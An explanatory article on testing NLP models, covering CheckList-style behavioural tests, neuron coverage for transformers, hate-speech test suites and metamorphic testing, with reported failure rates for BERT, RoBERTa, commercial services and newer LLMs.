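# Black-box behavioural testing of NLP models and white-box coverage methods

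## Testing a language model from outside and from inside

Behavioural testing and white-box coverage are two ways of checking natural language processing (NLP) models, the neural networks that classify, compare or write text. Behavioural testers work from outside the model, writing small inputs that probe one skill, such as handling negation, and comparing the outputs with what a competent system should produce. White-box coverage requires access to the model's internals. The tester runs a set of inputs through the model, records the numbers that its internal parts compute, and works out what share of those parts the set has exercised. Both methods come from software engineering. *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022) combines them for language models, using coverage to decide which behavioural tests to keep. How far this use of coverage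 makes sense depends on whether coverage means the same thing for a neural network as it does for an ordinary program.

### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Most evaluations start with held-out accuracy, not with behavioural tests or coverage measurements. Developers set aside part of their labelled data before training and later measure the fraction of those examples that the finished model gets right. ISTQB's *CTAI Syllabus v2.0*, a 2026 curriculum for people who test AI systems, describes a training set, a validation set for tuning the model, and a "holdout" set for testing the tuned model.

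Accuracy on held-out data is easy to compute and compare across models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave two reasons not to rely on it alone. Held-out examples often contain the same biases as the training data, so the score can overestimate how well a model will do in the real world. A single score also makes it hard to work out where a model fails or how to fix it.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method for writing behavioural tests, and their results show that similar overall accuracy can hide large differences between models. They tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from Google and Facebook, that decide whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. The models' accuracy on held-out data was nearly the same, at 91.1% and 91.3%. One behavioural test used pairs of questions that differed in a single word, such as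 what someone's life was like *before* becoming an agent and what it was like *after*. BERT wrongly classified every such pair as duplicates, while RoBERTa made no mistakes. On pairs that contrasted what a person is with what they used to be, RoBERTa did worse, failing 96.8% of cases to BERT's 61.8%.

A model can fail on a particular construction with little effect on its benchmark accuracy. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists 872 sentences in the development set of SST-2, a standard benchmark for sentiment analysis. If the sentiment of ten of those sentences depended on one construction and a model got all ten wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 1.1 points. The failure would not affect the score if no sentence in the set depended on that construction.

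A model that fails 100% of the cases in one test may still be useful in practice. CheckList's "before and after" cases come from a template, a sentence with slots for names and professions, so the test is close to asking one question many times. It shows that the fault exists but doesn't measure how often users would run into it.

### Test cases, oracles and the question of enough

*Software Testing*, a textbook chapter by Fraser and Rojas, defines a test case as a combination of input values and a test oracle, which specifies the output or behaviour that the tester expects. A test suite is a collection of test cases. For a function that squares numbers, the oracle can be a list of correct answers, such as 4 for an input of 2. For AI systems, the oracle is often the hard part of the test. A technical report on testing such systems (ISO/IEC, 2020) puts this "test oracle problem" first among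 the challenges, because testers find it difficult to determine the expected result.

The other difficulty is that nobody can run every test. Fraser and Rojas give the example of a function that takes two 32-bit integers. It has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need 585 years. There are even more possible English sentences. So testers have to choose a small subset of inputs, and they need a way to tell when they have tested enough, which software engineers call the question of adequacy.

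In 1975 the computer scientists Goodenough and Gerhart proposed that a test suite is adequate if passing it implies that the program contains no errors. Testers can rarely show that, so they use proxies, most of which rely on the fact that tests cannot reveal a fault in code they never execute. A coverage criterion lists things that the tests should exercise, and the coverage score is the share they have exercised. Testers can use the score to decide when to stop or to pick the next test. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, from a standard guide to software engineering, distinguishes "adequacy criteria" for judging a suite from "selection criteria" for choosing what goes into it. The difference matters for language models because a measure could work well for removing tests from a suite and still be a poor guide to the suite's quality.

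Black-box testing, in the textbook sense, assumes no knowledge of how a system works inside. The tester has only its interface and a specification of what it should do. White-box testing assumes access to the internals, usually the source code, and uses them to measure adequacy and guide the choice of tests. Behavioural testing of language models is black-box testing, so it can be done on systems whose internals are private. Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon by paying to send them text, although nobody outside those companies could have measured white-box coverage on them.

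### Code coverage on a five-line function

Suppose a cinema charges ten dollars for a ticket and half that for anyone 65 or older. A programmer writes the rule as a function but types a multiplication sign instead of a division sign on line 4.

```
1  def price(age):
2      p = 10
3      if age >= 65:
4          p = p * 2
5      return p
```

A tester tries age 30, expects 10 and gets 10, then tries age 40 with the same result. Both tests pass, and both run lines 2, 3 and 5 but skip line 4. Leaving aside line 1, which only names the function, the suite has executed three of the four statements, so its statement coverage is 75%. The second test did not raise coverage, and a hundred more customers under 65 would not either, because these inputs look different from outside but all take the same route through the program.

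A third test, with age 70, makes the condition on line 3 true, so line 4 runs for the first time. The function returns 20 instead of the expected 5, which reveals the fault. Statement coverage is now 100%.

Branch coverage is stricter because it requires each condition to come out both true and false at least once. The test at age 70 alone would execute every statement in the function but cover only one of the two outcomes on line 3. Adding either of the earlier tests covers the other.

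Coverage showed that no test had run line 4, but to find the fault, the tester still had to know that a 70-year-old should pay five dollars. Low coverage proves that a suite has a gap, but even full coverage does not prove that the program is correct. Suppose the programmer repairs line 4 but writes `age > 65` on line 3. All three tests pass with 100% statement and branch coverage, yet a customer who is exactly 65 pays double.

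### What researchers count in a network

A tester learns almost nothing about a neural network by measuring code coverage. The network's code mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and the same instructions run whatever the input. The rules that separate a good answer from a bad one lie in the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) tested networks that handled tasks such as recognising images and detecting malicious software. For most of them, a single randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage.

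Researchers therefore count the parts of the network that tests activate, instead of the code they run. A network consists of layers, each with many small computing elements called units or neurons. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the unit's activation for that input. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of units whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. The single input that had exercised all of the code covered less than 10% of the neurons.

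*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage, but also points out limits to the comparison. A line of code either runs or does not, whereas almost every test exercises almost every unit in a network, and the behaviour changes because the output values change. Someone therefore has to decide which values count as "exercised", a decision that the program in the cinema example did not require.

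The logical guarantee is weaker too. Line 4 could not cause a wrong price until a test ran it, but a unit below the threshold has still computed a number and may have passed it on. Pei and colleagues answer that a unit has less influence on later units as its output gets lower, and none when the output is zero. That is reasonable for units whose output cannot fall below zero, but less so for those that can produce large negative values. ISTQB says in its syllabus that these measures can help testers spot unexplored areas of a model. It adds that a network can also learn spurious correlations and arrive at "correct activations for incorrect reasons", so testers should also use other techniques.

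### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer replaces every vector with a new one of the same length, in two steps.

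The first step is attention, which lets information move between positions in the text. From the vector at each position i, the layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, which are themselves vectors. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j and converts the results into attention weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions m. The weights for a given position i lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Position i receives the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. In "The food is not poor", for instance, the position of "poor" might give a weight of 0.6 to "not" and spread the remaining 0.4 over the rest of the sentence, including itself. Its new vector would draw mostly on "not". A layer does this several times in parallel attention heads, each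 with its own learned weights.

In the second step, a small network of ordinary units processes each position separately, and the result goes up to the next layer.

Sekhon and colleagues count two kinds of unit. They treat every entry in every position's vector as a word-level unit, and every attention weight as a unit of its own. For the smaller version of BERT and texts of up to 128 tokens, they multiply 128 positions by 768 vector entries by 13 sets of vectors, which gives about 1.28 million word-level units. (The paper prints this product as roughly 0.1 million, apparently by mistake.) The attention weights, at 128 × 128 position pairs in each of 12 heads in each of 12 layers, add another 2.36 million.

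### The models and tasks that recur

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a transformer in two stages. In pre-training, they hid 15% of the tokens in a large body of unlabelled text and trained the model to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. In fine-tuning, they added one output layer and continued training the whole model on labelled examples for a particular task. Fine-tuning is fast enough that every result in the paper can be replicated from the pre-trained model in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised hardware. BERT-base, the smaller version, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". They kept the basic design, trained it for longer on over 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16, and dropped a secondary task in which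 BERT predicted whether one passage followed another.

Tests of these models often use two tasks from GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine language-understanding tasks assembled from existing datasets.

SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, including about 67,000 for training, which a model must label positive or negative. The lack of a neutral label complicates some behavioural tests. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral when the model put the probability of "positive" between one third and two thirds. By this measure, BERT failed 94.6% of their cases with short neutral sentences. This probably reflects its training labels at least as much as any gap in its handling of English.

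QQP (Quora Question Pairs) has about 364,000 training pairs, and the model must decide whether the two questions in a pair mean the same thing. About 63% of the pairs are not duplicates. A program that always answered "not a duplicate" would be right 63% of the time on data with that balance, so Wang and colleagues report a second score alongside accuracy. For their QQP experiments, Sekhon and colleagues used models fine-tuned on a different dataset, MRPC, which has only 3,700 training pairs. Those pairs come from online news, and 68% of them are equivalent. Some of the failures that Sekhon and colleagues count on QQP may come from the mismatch between the two datasets.

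BERT processes a whole text at once and returns a label. Generative large language models of the GPT type, the kind behind today's chat assistants, produce text one token at a time, feeding each new token back in as input, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The tester then has to judge free text, for which a list of correct labels is seldom enough. Measurement inside the model is also harder, because a classifier processes its input once per test, whereas a generative model computes new activations for every token it generates, and a coverage criterion has to specify which of them count.

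## How CheckList builds behavioural tests from capabilities and templates

CheckList helps testers decide what to test by giving them a list of language skills to work through. It also provides tools that turn one sentence into hundreds, so that they have enough sentences to test each skill properly. Ribeiro and colleagues released it as a method with an open-source program, applied it to commercial services and research models, and ran two studies of how other people used it.

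### The grid

A tester who uses CheckList fills in a grid with capabilities as rows and types of test as columns. A capability is a general language skill that most tasks use in some form. Programmers often test a system's components one at a time, but a language model has no separate component for negation or names, so the rows divide up its behaviour instead. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities, and the examples below come from their tests.

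| Capability | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | Words that matter for the task | "This was a good flight" is positive |
| Taxonomy | Synonyms, antonyms, categories | Becoming "more vocal" means becoming "more outspoken" |
| Robustness | Typos and irrelevant changes | "thanks" becomes "thakns" |
| Named entity recognition | Names of people and places | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" in a tweet to an airline |
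| Fairness | Equal treatment of social groups | "I am a black woman" is not negative |
| Temporal | The order of events | Someone who used to hate an airline and now likes it is positive |
| Negation | "Not" and its relatives | "The food is not poor" is not negative |
| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | "He" is Antonio and "she" is Melissa |
| Semantic role labelling | Who does what to whom | "Does Anna love Benjamin?" matches "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" |
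| Logic | Symmetry and consistency | If question A duplicates B, then B duplicates A |

Ribeiro and colleagues call the list a starting point and expect testers to add capabilities that suit their task. The method does not measure how much of a language the ten capabilities cover, or how much of a capability a given set of tests covers.

The first column holds minimum functionality tests (MFTs). An MFT is a set of simple sentences with known right answers that all test one behaviour, much like unit tests in software. For example, an MFT for negation might include "The food is not poor", which a sentiment model passes if it labels the sentence positive or neutral. The sentences are deliberately easy enough for any competent reader to get right, unlike the extreme or difficult ones that people often choose for challenge datasets. If a model with high benchmark accuracy fails them, it has probably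 learned a shortcut.

An invariance test (INV) changes an existing input in a way that should not change the model's prediction. In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the place names in tweets to airlines, assuming that a passenger's mood does not depend on whether the plane is going to Cuba or Canada. A model failed only if its predicted label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1.

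In a directional expectation test (DIR), a change to the input should move the output in a particular direction. Adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet to an airline should not make its sentiment more positive, so a model fails if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. Sometimes the tester expects a specific label. For example, if two duplicate questions ask about the population of England and the tester changes England to Turkey in only one, the model should label them as not duplicates.

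INV and DIR tests compare two outputs with each other, an idea Ribeiro and colleagues took from metamorphic testing in software engineering. The tests therefore work on unlabelled text, such as the airline tweets.

A cell of the grid can hold several tests or none. In an example grid for Google's sentiment service, the negation row has an MFT with a failure rate of 76.4% and nothing in the other two columns. The named entities row has an invariance test with a failure rate of 20.8%. An empty cell can mean that the test type does not suit the capability or that the tester has not thought of a test yet, and the grid does not show which.

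### From one sentence to 200 cases

A test often starts with a sentence that a model might get wrong, such as "I didn't love the food." The tester puts slots in place of the parts that could vary and lists words for each slot. The template and slots below come from CheckList, but the word lists are filled out for illustration.

```
Template:  I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.

NEGATION   didn't, don't, never, can't say I             4 entries
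POS_VERB   love, like, enjoy, recommend, appreciate      5 entries
THING      food, flight, service, seat, crew, pilot,
           cabin, lounge, airline, menu                 10 entries

Expected label: negative
```

The program then combines every entry in each list with every entry in the others (the Cartesian product). That gives 4 × 5 × 10 = 200 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I appreciate the menu". They all have the same right answer, so the tester only has to label the template once, not each sentence.

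The failure rate is the number of cases the model gets wrong divided by the total number of cases. Suppose a model answers "positive" whenever a case contains the phrase "can't say I", which occurs in 1 × 5 × 10 = 50 cases. If the model also gets 12 of the other 150 wrong, it fails 62 cases out of 200, or 31%. Sorting the failures by slot would show that 50 of the 62 contain the same phrase, so a developer would know what to investigate first. A tester who had thought of only the other three phrases would have seen 12 failures in 150 cases, or 8%, and might not have investigated further.

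The failure rate also depends heavily on the lists. If the tester added four more negations that the model handled perfectly, the test would have 400 cases and the rate would drop to 15.5%, although the model had not changed. Failure rates are therefore good for comparing two models on the same test, but much less useful for deciding which of two tests exposed the worse fault. Many of the 200 sentences are also near copies of each other, so they provide less information than 200 independently written ones would.

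Testers run out of words for their templates, so CheckList suggests more using RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained, like BERT, to fill in hidden words. If the tester writes "I really {mask} the flight", RoBERTa suggests words such as "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists, which can be reused in other tests. Sorting is necessary here because "loved" and "regret" both fit the sentence but require different sentiment labels. The tester can skip sorting for "This is a good {mask}", where almost any noun will do.

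The program can also combine RoBERTa's suggestions with WordNet, a database of word meanings, to find synonyms that fit the context. It comes with lists of first and last names, cities, countries, nationalities, religions and other common categories. However, a version of RoBERTa was also among the models tested. Some of the test sentences may have contained words that RoBERTa had rated as likely, which could have made them a little easier for that model.

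Perturbation functions, the other way to produce test cases in bulk, are small programs that edit existing text. They might swap two neighbouring letters, switch between "is not" and "isn't", change a person's name or add a random web address. They are harder to write than templates, but one function can turn a whole dataset into test cases. These cases also read more like natural text, because people wrote most of each sentence.

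Later researchers used language models for more of the process. In *SYNTHEVAL* (2024), LLaMA 2 wrote whole test sentences, which it and two sentiment classifiers then labelled separately. The researchers looked for constructions that the classifiers consistently got wrong, then used templates to confirm suspected weaknesses. One classifier, DistilBERT, had an accuracy of 91.0% on the SST-2 benchmark but got less than 1% right on two kinds of positive comparison.

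### What the tests found in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their sentiment tests on Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT-base and RoBERTa-base after fine-tuning them on SST-2, where the models reached accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8% respectively. The failure rates below, in per cent, are for the systems as tested then and do not show how the three companies' current products perform.

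| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFT: negated negative ("The food is not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| MFT: negation at the end of the sentence | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| MFT: neutral words between the negation and a positive word | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| MFT: sentiment that changed over time | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
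| INV: different location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| INV: random web address or Twitter handle added | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| DIR: negative phrase added | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

All three services failed on nearly every sentence like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" or like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." A system would make these mistakes if it relied on the strongest sentiment word and ignored negation far from it.

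Ribeiro and colleagues chose tests with high failure rates for publication, so these numbers overstate how often the services were wrong in general. The comparison between models is more informative. Leaving aside the tests that required a neutral answer, BERT and RoBERTa beat the commercial services on almost all the others. Ribeiro and colleagues had not expected this, because the services listed social media as one of their uses and had paying customers who reported faults, whereas the research models had learned sentiment from film reviews.

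They also compared the negation tests with the benchmark. About 18% of the sentences in SST-2's validation set contain negation, and BERT and RoBERTa labelled 91.5% and 93.9% of these correctly. This high accuracy hid a serious weakness in BERT, which failed 84.8% of the test cases where the negation came last. The results for RoBERTa are less clear. It failed only 2.6% and 7.2% of the cases in two of the negation tests and 30.2% in a third. Its one near-total failure was on negated neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", where it failed 95.4% of cases, but it had never seen a neutral label in training.

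A model can score well on the benchmark without understanding "not", because other words in a film review often reveal the verdict. If a reviewer calls a film dull, lifeless and not worth the ticket, the model can get the label right from "dull" and "lifeless" alone. The templates remove these other clues, so the correct label depends on "not".

The fairness tests illustrate that a pass can be weak evidence of fairness. The commercial services always correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" neutral. BERT always gave a negative label when the adjective was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and a positive one when it was "Asian" or "straight". Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the commercial services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

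BERT and RoBERTa had both beaten human accuracy on the Quora duplicate-question benchmark. In the behavioural tests, BERT failed to distinguish "he" from "she" in 79.0% of cases and RoBERTa in 96.6%. RoBERTa also failed every case that paired a question about becoming more optimistic with one about becoming less pessimistic. Swapping two letters changed 18.2% of BERT's answers and 12.0% of RoBERTa's, and reversing the order of the two questions changed 4.4% and 2.2%, respectively.

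A high failure rate in one such test could simply mean that a model favours one answer, since a model that always said "duplicate" would fail every test whose right answer was "not a duplicate". Ribeiro and colleagues' tests of active and passive sentences rule this out because they come in a pair with opposite right answers. In the first, the passive question means the same as the active one ("Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?"). In the second, it reverses who does what ("Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?"). A model that always gave the same answer would pass one of the two tests completely. RoBERTa failed 98.6% of the first and 100% of the second, so it labelled almost all the equivalent questions as different and all the reversed ones as duplicates.

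For the third task, reading comprehension, Ribeiro and colleagues used BERT-large fine-tuned on SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions about them. The model scored 93.2 out of 100 on the benchmark's F1 measure, which compares its answers with reference answers. Given that Aaron was an editor and Mark was an actor, it answered "Mark" when asked who was *not* an actor. It failed every case of this kind and every case that required matching "he" or "she" to a name.

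One template from this task works as a small controlled experiment on gender. The passage has the form "John is not a doctor, Mary is", and the question is "Who is a doctor?" When the woman was the doctor, the model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the researchers switched the names, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the bias reversed: the model wrongly picked the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5% of the time. A tester who pooled the two doctor versions in equal numbers would have seen a failure rate of about 46% and probably attributed it to negation, because the effect of gender is visible only when the results are split by slot.

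### Do testers find more bugs with it?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried CheckList with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service. The team already ran public benchmarks and its own benchmarks for problems such as negation and emojis, and it added new examples whenever customers reported a fault. In a session of about five hours, the team came up with roughly 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. Some covered cases that were new to the researchers, including hashtags such as "#IHateYou", wishes that imply a complaint ("I wish it was good") and sentences such as "There was no AC", which is negative only if the reader expects air conditioning.

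The team reported many previously unknown bugs and said it would make CheckList part of its development work. This evidence is encouraging, but its strength is hard to judge. Ribeiro and colleagues do not give the number of bugs, they helped the team implement its tests, and they ran no comparison session without CheckList. Five hours of organised searching by another method might have found bugs too. Ribeiro also worked for Microsoft, in its research division.

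The second study did have a comparison group. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people with at least intermediate NLP experience, eight from industry and ten from academia, and gave each two hours to test a version of BERT fine-tuned on the Quora pairs. A third received no further guidance, a third short descriptions of the capabilities, and a third the descriptions plus the template and fill-in tools. All participants wrote only MFTs because time was short. The table gives the average per participant.

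| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs of severity 3 or more | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Participants with the full set of tools found almost three times as many serious bugs as those without guidance. Most of the gain came with the list of capabilities, which raised the average from 2.2 bugs to 5.5. Templates added another 0.7, but that difference may be due to chance, because each group had only six people and results varied widely within the groups (plus or minus 1.7 bugs with capabilities alone and 0.9 with templates as well).

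The third group found 0.7 more bugs per person than the second, but multiplying the averages gives roughly 2,700 test cases per person in the third group and 50 in the second. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that people without templates often missed bugs because their cases were too alike, even when they were testing the right thing, so variety does seem to help. But if fifty times as many cases led to so few extra bugs, most of those cases cannot have added much.

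Participants judged the severity of the bugs they had found on a scale from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in production), where 3 meant that the bug was worth investigating and fixing. Ribeiro and colleagues had one new person, who had written no tests, rate the bugs again, and the totals were nearly the same. This makes it less likely that the gap between the groups came from participants rating their own discoveries generously, though the second set of ratings is still one person's opinion.

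### One suite for many models

CheckList treats the model as a black box, following the software engineering principle of decoupling tests from implementation. The tests for the cinema's price function would still work if the programmer rewrote the function from scratch, since they use only ages and prices. In the same way, a suite of sentences and expected labels does not depend on a model's architecture or training data, so researchers can run it on systems built after the suite was written. A tester who has measured a suite's coverage on BERT, however, has to measure it again on RoBERTa, because the units and weights are different.

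HateCheck, a 2021 suite for systems that detect hate speech, has 29 tests, most of them built from templates. They cover abilities such as recognising threats, negated hate and counter-speech, in which someone quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) ran its 3,728 cases on widely differing systems that could all label a sentence. They scored each system with macro-F1, which balances false alarms against misses, averages the result over the hateful and non-hateful classes, and has a maximum of 1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.974. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, scored 0.483, and BART-large-MNLI, an older classifier that received no definition of hate speech, scored 0.407.

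For models that take instructions, it is less obvious what counts as the "implementation". Fine-tuned BERT takes only a sentence and returns a label. A chat model also needs a prompt, and the wording affects the score, so a result from such a suite applies to the model and prompt together. Paschalides and colleagues split the question "is this hate speech?" into two, one about whether the text targets a group and one about whether it is abusive. On the same sentences, the score of a small model called Decider fell from 0.730 to 0.390, while GPT-6 Sol's hardly changed.

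An overall score for the suite also hides where a model fails, which is the problem CheckList was meant to solve. GPT-6 Sol's 0.976 could come from a few mistakes scattered over all 29 tests or from one test that it mostly fails, and a developer would need the failure rate for each test to know which.

Moving a suite to another language takes more work than moving it to another model. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted HateCheck's templates for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, using language models to draft translations and native speakers to correct them. Native speakers then checked 16,415 of the generated cases, and the researchers kept only the 13,579 for which all three annotators agreed on the label and found nothing unnatural. About one case in six was rejected, which is a reason for caution about filling slots by machine.

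Ng and colleagues tested twelve models without further training. OpenAI's o3 did best in all four languages, with F1 scores from 80.2 (out of 100) in Thai to 89.0 in Indonesian. The models tended to do well on threats and slurs. They were weakest on counter-speech and also struggled with negated hate, where a sentence contains hateful words but rejects the hateful claim. BERT and the commercial services of 2019 had made much the same mistakes.

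### Newer models on CheckList-style tests

Current models do far better than those services, but the improvement is uneven across capabilities. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison, because it tests BERT and several large language models on the same edited sentences from SST-2. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues consider templates too limited in variety, so they had GPT-4o make one small change to a real sentence, such as adding a typo or a negation. Human annotators removed bad edits and relabelled the rest. The score is the percentage of sentences on which a model went from right to wrong, or wrong to right, after the edit.

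| Edit to SST-2 sentences | BERT | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Active to passive | 9.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Added sentiment word or phrase | 19.0 | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Negation | 22.9 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

Spelling mistakes no longer affected the newer models, but negation still did. The gap between BERT and GPT-5 on negation could be due to chance, because each test had only about 100 sentences and the confidence intervals overlap (15.6 to 32.3 for BERT and 10.5 to 25.4 for GPT-5). Otmakhova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared Llama 3.1 models of different sizes on school mathematics problems. Increasing the size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters reduced the score for spelling mistakes from 10 to 2, but the score for negation only fell from 22 to 18.

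They also checked whether a model might find its own test sentences easy. GPT-4o's skill at producing a given kind of edit had no clear relation to how well it handled that edit when tested. This does not settle whether RoBERTa's suggestions in CheckList are easier for RoBERTa itself, but it makes the overlap between the model that helps write the tests and the model being tested seem less serious.

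Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, stayed closer to CheckList, using its capabilities to edit 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions. On sentiment, without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 84% to 88% of cases for each capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 74% to 90%. Negated questions were harder, with pass rates of 66% and 60%. With only 50 items, one answer changes a pass rate by two percentage points, so most of the differences between capabilities mean little. Some failures are also debatable. In one, the label changed from negative to neutral when "The traffic is heavy" became "She thinks the traffic is heavy", and a careful reader might make the same change. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a much larger study, reports an average failure rate of 18% over 36 kinds of test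 that compare outputs before and after a change.

The most recent results on negation come from *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which uses pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" In CheckList's terms this is a directional test, because the second answer has to differ from the first. Counting only pairs in which the model answered the original question correctly, the eight models tested gave the same answer again in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The open models examined more closely were more likely to repeat answers they had been more confident in.

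GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.974 on HateCheck, a suite with its own negation tests. That average could hide one weak test, but it leaves little room for a failure rate near 52% across the suite. Recognising that a sentence rejects a hateful claim and naming a city that is not Madrid are evidently different problems for the model, although both would go in the negation row of CheckList's grid. A good result in that row for one task is therefore weak evidence about the same row for another task. The question about Spain is also strange. Yoon and colleagues checked that their negated questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but a model trained on human conversation may have learned that people who ask such a question have usually made a mistake.

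## Judging answers when there is no answer key

A CheckList template comes with its label, but someone has to read each of a million customer messages and decide on an answer, and people may disagree about what a correct summary or reply looks like. This is how the oracle problem arises in language tasks. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that pre-trained models have made the problem worse in one respect, because developers no longer need to label thousands of examples for training and so often have no labelled examples for testing.

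Metamorphic testing, which the computer scientists Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998, tests a system without labels by comparing its outputs with each other. A tester may not know the square of 7,319, but does know that −7,319 has the same square. If a program returns different results for the two, at least one of them is wrong. The rule that links the results is called a metamorphic relation, and this one holds for every number. CheckList's invariance and directional tests apply the same idea to text.

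### Two relations as formulas

Let f(x) be the probability of "positive" that a sentiment model computes for a text x, and let T be a change to the text, such as swapping one city for another. In its strictest form, an invariance relation requires f(T(x)) = f(x). Almost any edit shifts the probability slightly. With the tolerance of 0.1 that Ribeiro and colleagues used, the test fails only if:

label(f(T(x))) ≠ label(f(x)) and |f(T(x)) − f(x)| > 0.1

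For a directional test in which T adds a negative phrase, the relation is f(T(x)) ≤ f(x). With the same tolerance, the test fails if:

f(T(x)) − f(x) > 0.1

If T adds a positive phrase, f(x) and f(T(x)) change places.

Suppose a model has two labels and switches from negative to positive at a probability of 0.5. A change from 0.53 to 0.47 flips the label but passes the invariance test, because the probability moved by only 0.06. That seems reasonable, since the model was close to undecided both times. A fall from 0.98 to 0.55 also passes, because the label stays positive, even though changing the city name removed nearly all of the model's confidence. Testers who want to catch such drops in confidence need a stricter rule.

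A model can also pass these tests by being wrong in the same way every time. A program that returned 0.9 for every text would pass every invariance test and every directional test of the form above, because its output never changes. Only a relation that requires the output to change, such as one in which T adds a negation, would catch it. More realistically, a model that misclassifies sarcastic text will probably make the same error on a sarcastic tweet about Boston and on the same tweet about Denver, and so pass the invariance test.

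### How LLMORPH runs a test

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes an open-source program that automates metamorphic testing for large language models. The user supplies unlabelled texts, a prompt that explains the task, and a choice of relations. The program changes each text (the "source input") as the relation specifies to produce a "follow-up input". Ordinary code makes simple changes, such as adding spaces, and a language model makes harder ones, such as paraphrasing.

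The model under test then answers both versions under the same task prompt, and the program compares the answers. It can compare fixed labels exactly, and it treats numerical scores as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1. It computes a similarity score for free text. The final report lists each test's inputs and outputs and whether they violated the relation.

In one test, GPT-4o received a one-sentence passage that gave "cirque" as the name for the area where a glacier forms. When asked which geological features glaciers form, it answered "unknown", but after the program added random spaces, it answered "cirque". The program recorded a violation because extra spaces should not change the answer. It did not need the correct answer to do this. The correct answer was "unknown", because the prompt told the model to use only the passage, which does not mention anything that glaciers create.

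### When the expectation is at fault

Changing the sign of a number never changes its square, but editing a text may change meaning that the relation assumes stays the same. A violation of the relation is evidence against the model only if the edit kept that meaning.

Replacing a word with a synonym can change the correct output. Cho and colleagues note that replacing "tallest" with "highest" leaves the meaning of a question about buildings unchanged, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may make it more positive. A higher sentiment score would then be correct.

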